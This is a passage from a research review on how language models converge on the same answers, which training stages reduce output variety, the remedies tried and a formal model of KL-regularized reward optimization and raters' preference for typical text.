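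The fall on the first test is less alarming than it looks. GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, reached the 75th percentile, and Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 both reached the 82nd. The comparison with 2023 also relies on other researchers' experiments, and small changes in the prompt can have large effects. Claude 3.5, for example, rose from the 49th percentile to the 78th when the prompt named the test.

Even a reliable decline in these scores would not show convergence, because the Divergent Association Task measures how unrelated the ten words are within a single list. If every model gave the same ten unrelated words, they would all score well. Patel and colleagues cite a study in which "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of models' lists, which suggests something like this happens.

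### What a fair comparison would need

All these studies use whichever models happen to be available, so the generations differ in more than age.

A study that tested one model per generation could find very different trends depending on which models it picked. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on the same day, and they scored 1.60, 1.94 and 1.99 bits in the census, a range nearly half as large as the total fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol. Qiu and colleagues chose models of similar size where they could, but their Qwen models still went from 14 billion parameters to 9 billion, and their latest Olmo model has a different architecture. A study designed to measure the trend would choose its developers and size tiers in advance and test several models from each.

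Many recent models also reason before they answer, which the oldest ones did not. In the census, reasoning made answers more conventional by about half a bit on average. That is as large as many of the changes between generations, so reasoning may account for some of the newer models' conformity. Qiu and colleagues turned reasoning off in the models that allow both modes, which makes the comparison fairer but less like what users see. Testing every such model both ways would show how much difference reasoning makes.

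Default settings also complicate comparisons between generations. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models seem to ignore the requested temperature, so a researcher who requests the same temperature from GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol may not get the same degree of randomness. Researchers can avoid this problem by using models with downloadable weights, where they can set the temperature themselves.

The study would also need to collect many answers per prompt from each model, to separate repetition within a model from convergence between models, and to compare each model with its contemporaries. Its margins of error would have to allow for the choice of developers as well as the choice of prompts. A new group of people should answer the same prompts each year, since people's answers may also change, perhaps because they use chatbots.

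Researchers can't do all of this in retrospect, because companies withdraw old models, and those still available may not be typical. They would have to test each model when it comes out and keep the answers, which seems feasible, at least for short answers. Parikh repeated part of his census on 41 models about three months later, and the overall distribution of answers differed from the original hardly more than two random halves of the same data would differ from each other.

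But developers can train on a fixed public test. Parikh predicts that models released after his census will give more varied answers, or at least say "serendipity" less often. If they do, researchers would need a second, secret set of prompts to tell whether the models had become more varied in general or had just learned to avoid one word.

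## At which stage of training is variety lost, and can it be recovered?

A few developers publish *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved after each stage of training. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same prompts and see where the answers become less varied. Comparing finished models can't show this, because developers change many things between releases. A loss of variety caused by training for high scores should appear at preference optimization or later, whereas favourite answers that come from shared data should already be present in the base model.

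### The early case against RLHF

For several years, researchers mostly blamed RLHF for the loss of variety. Parikh traces the idea to a 2022 post by Janus on the forum LessWrong about "mode collapse", in which a model settles on a few outputs. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF helped models generalize but made their outputs less varied. Fortier and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 whose results fit this explanation. Murthy and colleagues found less conceptual variety in assistants than in base models, for example in the colours they associated with words. West and Potts found that base models did better at tasks that call for randomness or creativity.

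An assistant has usually been through both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimization, so comparing it with a base model can't show which stage is responsible for the lost variety. Researchers needed checkpoints saved between the stages.

### Similar answers straight after SFT

Fortier and colleagues tested checkpoints from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, two families of open models from the Allen Institute. The Tülu models start from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Each checkpoint answered each of 100 open-ended prompts from Infinity-Chat 50 times, and the researchers averaged the embedding similarity between its answers to the same prompt.

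| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

They conclude that convergence is already strong after SFT and that later stages add little. The Olmo figures support this better than the Tülu figures. After SFT, Tülu's scores are barely above the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas, and they rise clearly above that range only at DPO. Still, the prompts that produced the most similar answers at one stage mostly did so at the next (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99), so DPO seems to strengthen existing tendencies.

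This experiment leaves out the base models, which don't reliably answer questions. It therefore can't show whether SFT creates the convergence or exposes it.

### One metaphor in the training data

To find out, Fortier and colleagues ran their own SFT on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 950 general examples and 30 that showed how to write a metaphor in the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the comparisons the researchers expected for those topics.

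The trained model still tended to repeat certain comparisons. It often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Hope was the only subject without a dominant comparison. Since the examples taught the model only the format, these tendencies probably came from the base model.

The researchers then trained new versions with one extra metaphor per topic. When that metaphor used the model's most common comparison, the comparison's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic, but when it used the sixth most common, that comparison's share reached only 1% to 12%. They also tried food metaphors, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". The model did not adopt these, even though training went through the full set of examples 14 times, and it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

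Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it is too strong. In their own follow-up, the model learned the sandwich metaphor when it appeared five to seven times, in less than 1% of the examples. Developers' SFT data contain millions of examples, many written by the same few models, so a habit of one of those models could recur far more than seven times. Nobody knows what share of such a data set an unfamiliar answer would have to make up for a model to learn it.

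### Are base models already repetitive?

Fortier and colleagues also tested base models directly, giving Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 three kinds of prompt. The plain prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", which the model had to continue. The second gave three well-known metaphors as examples. The third put "Sure! Happy to help." before the plain prompt, as a chatbot might.

The answers varied most with the plain prompt, where they compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm, and least with the chatbot-style prompt.

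| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

A base model with no training on ratings or rewards can be about as repetitive as an assistant. For doubt and language, all three have the same most frequent choice.

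SFT may do more than uncover a fixed set of favourites in the base model. Base models can have several favourites, and the prompt affects which one appears. In one test, 82% of answers about time used a river when the prompt gave well-known metaphors as examples. With less conventional examples, 27% did, and most of the other answers were spread over 26 different comparisons. The favourites can also change later. The base version of Olmo favoured the thief, but in the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print, every later checkpoint of Olmo and Tülu used the river. The samples include only one answer per checkpoint, but they suggest that the models may converge on the river only after SFT.

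Another problem with the chatbot-style prompt is that a base model continuing it may be imitating existing chatbots. A phrase like "Sure! Happy to help." probably appears in recent training text mainly where someone has posted a chatbot's reply. Qwen3 needed the least prompting to converge, and Fortier and colleagues similarly suggest this may be because it had seen more assistant-like text.

### One-word answers at each stage

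Parikh ran his one-word census on open checkpoints, each of which answered all 96 prompts 20 times. The table gives each checkpoint's surprisal, scored against the 105 chatbots in the census, and the entropy of its own answers, both in bits.

| Checkpoints | Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Surprisal | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| | Entropy | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
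| Olmo 3 7B | Surprisal | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| | Entropy | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Surprisal | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |
| | Entropy | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for 92% of the total fall in surprisal for the largest model and 81% for the smaller Olmo. Variety also falls mostly during SFT in the largest model, where the average entropy corresponds to about nine equally common answers per category at the start, two and a half after SFT, and just over two at the end. Tülu moves slightly away from the other chatbots after SFT.

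These figures exaggerate the effect of SFT, because a base model given "Name a tree" may write more instructions or change the subject instead of answering, and this looks like unusual variety. Parikh therefore ran a second test that didn't require the model to answer. He took the chatbots' most common answers in each category, about six on average, and checked which of them the model assigned the highest probability.

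The base models ranked the chatbots' favourite first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. SFT did not raise that share, which for the largest Olmo was 68% both before and after. It did increase the favourite's probability in that model, relative to the other candidates, from 0.44 to 0.58. The base model already tended to give oak a higher probability than the other popular trees. SFT mainly trained it to give an answer, and to give the probable one more often.

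This is the best evidence that many of the shared favourites predate any training for approval, but it has limits. The test only compared answers that chatbots often give, so it would not detect a base model's preference for any other answer. The base version of Olmo 3 could also have picked up some favourites from chatbot-written text in its training data.

### What the base models learned

Base models don't simply prefer common words. In the census's word-frequency test, the chatbots' favourites were rarely the most common words available. Parikh found that more common words do tend to receive more answers within a category (an average rank correlation of 0.30), but that a favourite which is a very common word is no more likely to dominate its category (a correlation of 0.08).

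The test's design favoured the frequency explanation, because it considered only words that some chatbot had given and counted every meaning of each word. Fortier and colleagues also report, from a preliminary analysis, that frequency in the training text can't predict which metaphors a model will favour. Whatever the base models learned must depend on context, such as which tree people name when they need an example of a tree. No one has yet traced these preferences to particular texts.

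### Where "serendipity" came from

"Serendipity", the most famous answer in the census, doesn't fit this pattern. Parikh prompted each checkpoint of Olmo 3.1 32B about 200 times to pick a word. "Serendipity" never appeared in the base model's answers. It was the most common answer after SFT, at 14%, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

"Serendipity" is rare in the SFT data, appearing in 395 of 2.15 million examples. Some examples teach the model to use software tools, including an imaginary tool that returns a random word. A language model wrote the tool's replies, and the most common was "serendipity", which came up 21 times. Olmo may therefore have picked up the word from replies that another model wrote as random choices.

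The evidence for this is only a correlation. Olmo 3 7B and Tülu never produced the word in 50 attempts at any stage, so whatever produced it in the larger model does not do so in every model. Parikh suggests training a base model with and without the relevant examples, which would test the idea directly. Accumulated optimization is a poor explanation in this case, since the larger model learned the word through imitation and used it less once training began to select for preferred answers.

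### Three versions of the same model

All these experiments used much the same order of training stages, so they can't separate the effect of a training method from that of its data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared three versions of Olmo 3 7B trained from the same base model.

- *Think* reasons before it answers. Its SFT examples came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.
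- *Instruct* answers directly. Its SFT examples came from a broader range of sources, including several GPT models.
- *RL-Zero* skips SFT and DPO and goes straight to reinforcement learning. There are six variants, with rewards for different skills.

The models produced 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. The table shows how much the average embedding distance between answers changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

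| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

In the Instruct row, SFT started from the Think checkpoint, which had only 38% of the original variety left, rather than from the base model. This second round of SFT, on different data, raised the figure to 62%, and DPO then removed almost all of the gain.

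SFT can therefore reduce variety or restore some of it. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that Think lost so much because it learned from only two models, and they advise developers to use more. That is plausible, but Think and Instruct also differ in their starting points and in whether they reason. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to change only the number of source models.

The RL-Zero result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have to destroy variety. But the RL-Zero variants were also much less capable, solving 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 93% for Think. And reinforcement learning did narrow answers in Instruct, where that stage alone removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K.

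Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the loss of variety. When they made Think answer without reasoning, its accuracy fell by up to 32% on mathematics and code, but with small exceptions its answers were no more varied. The loss seems to come from what the model learned during training, so a user can't undo it by switching reasoning off.

### Variety that nobody wants back

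Training can reduce variety just by removing mistakes, since a model that gives ten different wrong answers to a sum is more varied than one that gets it right every time. To separate this effect from the loss of good alternatives, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance between answers twice, first for all answers and then for correct ones only. If variety falls just as much among correct answers, the training has removed good alternatives, but if it hardly falls among them, the training has mostly removed mistakes.

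| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57% to 64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

The method works only where someone can check the answers, so it can't show how much of the loss matters in stories or opinions, where variety is most valuable. On story prompts, the average distance between answers fell from 0.54 for the base model to about 0.20 for both Think and Instruct. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested topics, Think lost 78% of its variety, yet in a separate test its PRISM answers still often contradicted each other. The answers may express different positions in similar language, or the model may just be inconsistent.

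### Longer answers keep converging

One-word answers change little after SFT, but longer ones change more. Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 at corresponding checkpoints. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers was 0.252 after SFT, fell by nearly a third to 0.172 after DPO, and was 0.164 after RLVR. The answers also became more alike in their wording and when compared sentence by sentence.

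Part of this convergence may come from each model repeating itself more. The same institute developed both sets of checkpoints, so the result may not apply to models from rival companies. The two models also became more alike in content but not in style. Differences in their use of headers, stock openings and stock closings appeared during SFT and kept growing.

*Narrative Flattening* (2026) also finds that the narrowing continues after SFT. The researchers cut human stories short at set points and had the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of one model continue them. They compared how the themes developed, how much emotion the continuations expressed and how varied the language was. Each stage narrowed the continuations further on all three.

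This test is particularly fair to a base model because the model was trained to continue text, so it needs no examples and doesn't have to imitate a chatbot. The finding is therefore good evidence that SFT reduces variety in addition to teaching the model to answer. However, the study follows only one series of checkpoints, and stories may lose more variety than other kinds of text.

### Why studies blame different stages

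Karouzos and colleagues report that one study of stories found the steepest drop in variety at DPO, while another study attributed the loss in reasoning tasks to SFT. Parikh cites work from 2026 that traces repetition among a single model's outputs to preference optimization. Most of these findings are compatible because the studies measure different things.

The length of an answer affects when variety is lost. Parikh notes earlier research showing that assistant training concentrates probability most strongly at the start of a reply. A one-word answer has only a start, so SFT may leave little variety for later stages to remove. A story can still become more predictable at many points after its opening.

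The measured change in variety also depends on whether a study compares wording or meaning. In Think's stories, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80, while the embedding distance, which compares meanings, fell by more than half.

The hardest problem is deciding how varied the base model was to begin with. A plain prompt produces scattered, sometimes irrelevant text, which makes the loss at SFT look large. A chatbot-style prompt can produce such repetitive answers that SFT seems to cause hardly any loss. Because Qiu and colleagues give their base models examples to follow, they treat those models only as a rough reference. Sampling temperature also affects the comparison. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. This keeps the comparison consistent but probably understates the base model's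 normal variety.

The experiments rule out the simplest version of the accumulated-optimization explanation, in which variety survives until developers start training for approval. Many favourites already exist in the base model, and much of the narrowing happens during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), when the model is only imitating examples. But those examples may have been written by an earlier language model trained with preference optimization. SFT would then pass on the variety loss that preference optimization caused in the earlier model, and researchers could not detect this from the later model's checkpoints.

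### Can a better prompt bring it back?

If training only makes the rarer answers less probable, users might be able to recover them without retraining. But when Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling method that its creators claim increases variety, in the Artificial Hivemind study, the answers remained very similar. They concluded that developers would have to train models differently.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that one method's failure is weak evidence about the others, especially when that method is min-p. They reanalysed the human ratings that min-p's developers had published and found no sign that min-p increased variety in the first place.

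Changing the temperature also has a limited effect. In the Llama model that Fortier and colleagues trained, raising it from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced the most common metaphor's average share from 39% to 28%, but the most common metaphor did not change for any of the five topics.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead reworded the prompt, writing five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about time" before collecting any data. They tested these on the same topics and models as in their first experiment. One asked for a "creative" metaphor, another told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and a third told it to work out what most language models would say and then choose something else.

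All five prompts increased the variety of the embeddings. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising the effective number of directions of variation from 17 to 29 for one model's answers and from 44 to 120 for all models' answers together. Longer answers don't explain this, because the poet prompt produced the shortest ones.

The variety of ideas increased much less. A language model sorted the answers by their central idea. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of the answers it could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. These figures are uncertain because the model failed to classify about twice as many answers under those prompts. The prompts had less effect on the differences between models, and no effect on one of the three measures of those differences. A user who asks for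 originality may therefore get more varied answers from one chatbot without a second chatbot's answer being any more independent of the first's.

Asking a model for several answers at once may recover more variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors about time, 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in responses that offered several options. A technique called *verbalized sampling* prompts the model for several answers, each with a probability, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

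### The usual unusual fruit

Even when a prompt steers models away from their usual answer, they may all give the same few alternatives. Parikh asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit, and they gave 12 different fruits, compared with four when he asked for any fruit. But durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%, so two answers picked at random would match almost a third of the time.

Parikh concludes that models asked for something different converge on a new favourite. People might do this too, since durian is an obvious choice for anyone who knows it. Without human answers to the same prompt, we can't tell whether models choose the same unusual answer more often than people do.

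This also explains how Schaeffer and colleagues could find much more variety in the embeddings than in the ideas. Models have many rare answers available, but when told to be original they seem to give only a few of them. A prompt that asks for something more specific, such as a tropical fruit or a metaphor from cookery, might avoid this, but then the user has to supply the variety.

### Retraining with the base model's answers

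Developers can also try to restore variety with further training. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) illustrate the loss of variety by asking the assistant version of Qwen3-4B ten times to invent a monster for a game set underground. All ten were translucent child spirits, with names such as Hollow Echo and Hollow Glimmer.

Their method, ReDiPO, uses DPO, one of the techniques that researchers have blamed for the loss. It works in four steps.

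1. The base model and the assistant each answer a prompt 16 times.
2. The assistant rewrites the base model's answers in its own style, keeping the subject the same.
3. Other models remove unsafe answers and those that follow the instructions badly.
4. The remaining answers form pairs of similar quality, and training favours the more unusual answer in each pair.

"Unusual" has an exact definition. For an answer *r*, it is

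*D*(*r*) = 1 − max sim(*r*, *r*′)

where *r*′ ranges over the other answers to the same prompt and sim is their embedding similarity. An answer therefore scores low if even one other answer closely resembles it. Matching the pairs for quality matters because the model would otherwise learn that any strange answer was good.

Samuel and colleagues tested the result on NoveltyBench, which counts how many of ten answers differ meaningfully. They also trained each assistant with ordinary DPO, where the preferred answer was the one with the higher reward.

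| Model | Base | Assistant | After ordinary DPO | After ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO recovered between 55% and 72% of the difference in variety between the assistant and its base model. Prompting the assistants to give diverse answers recovered much less. When the researchers chose the training pairs at random, Olmo scored only 5.76, so the gain came from favouring unusual answers rather than from extra training.

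The same algorithm can thus widen or narrow the range of a model's answers, depending on which answer in each pair is marked as preferred. Choosing that answer by reward clearly reduced variety in Llama, slightly reduced it in Olmo and made no difference in Qwen, which had little variety left. This supports part of the case against optimizing for approval, since a reward model that scores familiar text higher would reduce variety. It also shows that training at this stage doesn't have to reduce variety.

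ReDiPO reduced quality slightly. Llama met the requirements of 68% of precise instructions after ReDiPO, down from 74%, and Qwen's score in conversation fell from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell slightly for all three models. A rival method, DDPO, produced more variety in Qwen, with 6.83 distinct answers compared with 5.88 for ReDiPO on the same prompts. But far more harmful requests succeeded with DDPO (30% compared with 8%), and Qwen's score in conversation was about two points lower than with ReDiPO.

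These results come from single training runs on small models. The rewriting step also lost some of the base models' ideas. In a check of 30 answers per model, it kept the subject at least partly intact in 93% of Olmo's answers and 70% of Qwen's.

ReDiPO shows that developers can restore variety to an assistant, but not that the assistant still had it before retraining. Many of the new answers came from the base model, so the assistant may have relearned them. Because the method needs the base model, outsiders can't use it on most commercial chatbots. Samuel and colleagues also didn't test whether the retrained models differed more from each other. Base models already share many of their most common answers, so if every developer used the method, each chatbot might repeat itself less but still share its most common answers with its rivals.

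## How does optimizing for approval narrow a model's answers?

When Samuel and colleagues trained an assistant version of Llama to prefer whichever answer a reward model scored higher, it gave fewer distinct answers. Whether a model rewarded for good answers learns to give all of them depends on how training balances the reward against staying close to the original model. A short piece of mathematics describes this balance and also shows when a loss of variety carries over to the next model and when it makes rival companies' models more alike.

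### The best compromise between reward and change

In RLHF, developers want high rewards, but they don't want the model to drift far from its starting point, partly because a reward model is less reliable on text unlike its training examples. They therefore subtract a penalty for change. For a single prompt, training looks for the distribution π that maximizes

Σ π(*y*) *R*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) ln [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)]

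Here *y* is a possible answer, *R*(*y*) is its reward, π₀(*y*) is the probability the model gave it before this round of training, and π(*y*) is its new probability. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one, this time with natural logarithms, and β sets the weight of the penalty on that divergence.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This is only possible if *R*(*y*) − β ln [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)] has the same value for every answer. If we call that value *c* and rearrange, we get

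ln π(*y*) = ln π₀(*y*) + (*R*(*y*) − *c*) / β

and taking exponentials gives the new distribution:

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) e^(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of π₀(*y*) e^(*R*(*y*)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. So training multiplies each old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. DPO has the same optimum in theory.

A second proof, in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), shows there is only one optimum. It rewrites the objective as β ln *Z* minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. That divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so every other distribution scores lower than π\*.

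If developers keep training a model with the same rewards, β and reference model, it should therefore approach π\* and then stop changing. To narrow its answers further, they have to change one of the three.

### Why the optimum often has a single peak

Comparing two answers, *a* and *b*, removes *Z* from the formula:

π\*(*a*) / π\*(*b*) = [π₀(*a*) / π₀(*b*)] × e^((*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*))/β)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to explain why common settings favour a single kind of answer. When β is low, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. Suppose two metaphors start out equally probable and the reward model scores one of them 0.01 higher. With β at 0.01, that metaphor becomes 2.7 times as probable as the other. With β at 0.001, which the paper gives as an example of a weak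 penalty, it becomes about 22,000 times as probable. A reward model probably can't judge metaphors to within 0.01, so training may discard a good one because of noise.

Equal rewards don't help rare answers either. If an automatic check gives every correct solution the same score, the exponential factor is the same for all of them, so their ratios don't change. A valid method that was a hundred times rarer than the usual one remains a hundred times rarer, however low β is. In this case training has preserved an existing peak rather than created one. The paper's title makes this difference easy to miss.

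*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because any answer with some probability before training still has some afterward. That is true, but users will almost never see a metaphor that appears once in 22,000 attempts.

Without any penalty (β = 0), the formula no longer applies. Maximizing reward alone then gives a model an incentive to put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, as *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing the average reward itself creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes it.

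The formula shows the direction in which training pushes a model but not how far a particular run will go, and real training may end well before it reaches any of these optima. Karouzos and colleagues report that Olmo 3 Think's answers became slightly more varied during its reinforcement learning stage, even though that stage had no KL penalty.

GX-Chen and colleagues also propose raising the reward of good but improbable answers until the formula makes them as probable as a common good answer. An answer a quarter as probable as the common one would need an extra reward of β ln 4, or about 1.4β. They report that this increased variety without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. Because the remedy changes only the rewards, its success supports their view that the objective causes much of the loss of variety, whichever algorithm developers use to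 optimize it.

### Raters prefer familiar text

The formula so far doesn't narrow a set of answers that all get the same reward, but equally good answers may get different rewards. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a *typicality bias*, a tendency to prefer familiar text independent of its quality. They cite psychological research in which people came to like things they had seen often and judged text that was easy to process as truer and better.

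Their model of the reward adds a bonus for familiarity. Leaving out a noise term that cancels later, it is

*R*(*y*) = *T*(*y*) + α ln π₀(*y*)

where *T*(*y*) is the answer's true worth and α is the strength of the bias. The base model's probability π₀(*y*) stands in for familiarity, since a base model learns which text is common. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) e^(*T*(*y*)/β)

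where ∝ means "is proportional to". Among equally good answers the last factor cancels, and training raises each old probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α is zero, the power is 1 and nothing changes. If α is positive, common answers become more common, and a lower β strengthens the effect. For one-word answers, a power of 2 does the same as halving the sampling temperature. The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose amounts to an opposite bias, with α = −β among the good answers. The power is then 0, which makes all of them equally probable.

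*Verbalized Sampling* tests raters for this bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. It takes 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checks whether raters gave higher helpfulness ratings to the response with the higher probability under a base model. The estimated strength of the bias, α, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Increasing the difference in typicality from one standard deviation below its average to one above raised a response's predicted chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

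However, equally correct answers aren't always equally good. A clear, well-organized answer may be both more probable and more helpful, and this method would count part of its advantage as bias. Dividing 0.57 by a developer's β also wouldn't give the power for a real chatbot, because the estimates use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is 200 times as large for a 200-token answer.

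A second test used five base models and 2,500 pairs of preferred and rejected responses from each of four datasets. The models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, where chance would give 50%. This is weaker evidence of bias, since the pairs were not matched for correctness and better responses might be more probable anyway. The preferred response was also more probable in 57.5% to 60.2% of pairs from UltraFeedback, where the ratings came from GPT-4, so replacing human raters with a model may not remove the bias.

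Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would contain it, because the preferences themselves are biased. The paper also cautions that narrowing is not inevitable, having found that models can be more varied than the distribution they are supposed to match, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct the error in either direction.

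Researchers could measure how much typicality bias contributes to the loss of variety by training the same model on two sets of ratings, one with the bias and one without. Samuel and colleagues' retraining method, ReDiPO, comes fairly close to this experiment, because it increased variety by favouring the more unusual of two similarly good answers.

### When does the narrowing compound?

Suppose a base model has learned from human text to name four trees, all equally good answers, with probabilities of 0.4 for oak, 0.3 for maple, 0.2 for pine and 0.1 for willow. If α = β, one round of training squares these probabilities, giving 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.30, gives new probabilities of 0.53 for oak, 0.30 for maple, 0.13 for pine and 0.03 for willow.

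If a second round starts from this result, and raters now find the first model's most common answers the most typical, training squares the probabilities again. They become 0.72, 0.23, 0.05 and 0.003. Willow has gone from one answer in ten to about one in 350, although nobody judged it a worse answer than oak.

But if the company trains its next model afresh on human text, with raters whose taste hasn't changed, the second model ends up with the same 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03 as the first. The company could do this for ten generations without narrowing the answers any further. Whether the narrowing compounds therefore depends on what each model inherits from the one before.

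The table shows some cases between these extremes. In each, the second model goes through one round of training with α = β. The starting point and the raters' idea of what is typical may each come from human text or from the first model.

| The second model starts from | Raters find typical | Oak | Maple | Pine | Willow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Human text | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
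| Half human text, half the first model's answers | Human text | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| The first model's weights | Human text | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Human text | The first model's answers | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| The first model's weights | The first model's answers | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

Inheriting weights is the most direct route, because the old optimum becomes the new starting point. Even then, the narrowing is slower if raters keep their original taste than if their taste follows the model. After *n* rounds, the power is *n* + 1 in the first case and 2ⁿ in the second, so it reaches 8 after seven rounds rather than three. People's sense of what is familiar presumably changes slowly, although it could shift as they read more chatbot text.

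*Synthetic data* has a similar but weaker effect, which depends on how much of it developers use and which models generated it. Inheritance doesn't have to narrow the answers. For example, Olmo 3 Instruct regained some variety from its second round of supervised fine-tuning.

The fourth row describes a *reward model* or judge trained on the first model's answers. A second model trained with it narrows as much as if it had started from the first model's weights, even though it was never trained on those answers directly. According to Karouzos and colleagues, GPT models judged some of the preference pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct. The UltraFeedback result doesn't settle whether these judges give higher ratings to answers they would be likely to write themselves.

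Training on old ratings does less harm if people compared a wide range of answers, because the ratings then only repeat the raters' original bias. It could do more harm if the answers came from a model that had already narrowed. Answers that such a model rarely gives would hardly ever appear in the comparisons, so a reward model trained on those comparisons would have little basis for scoring them.

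These figures depend on very simple assumptions. Real answers are never all exactly equal in worth, nobody outside the companies knows the values of α and β, and training may stop before it reaches the optimum. The example still shows that successive releases can go through heavy preference optimization without their range of answers narrowing steadily from one release to the next.

### Two developers with different favourites

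Two companies can each narrow their model's answers without making the two models more alike. Suppose both models initially choose among the four trees. The chance that they name the same tree is the sum, over all the trees, of one model's probability times the other's. If both models start with the same probabilities, that is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.30. If the second model instead starts with 0.4 for maple and 0.3 for oak, the chance is 0.29.

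| Power | Same ranking | Top two swapped | Top two swapped, but raters share a taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.78 |

In the first two columns of results, each company's raters reward whatever its own model finds typical. When both models rank the trees in the same order, their agreement rises towards 100%. When the top two trees are swapped, agreement rises slightly at first, because both models drop pine and willow, but then falls as one settles on oak and the other on maple. The models become equally repetitive in both cases, and at a power of 8, two answers from the same model match 83% of the time. Narrowing alone makes developers' models alike only if they start with the same favourite.

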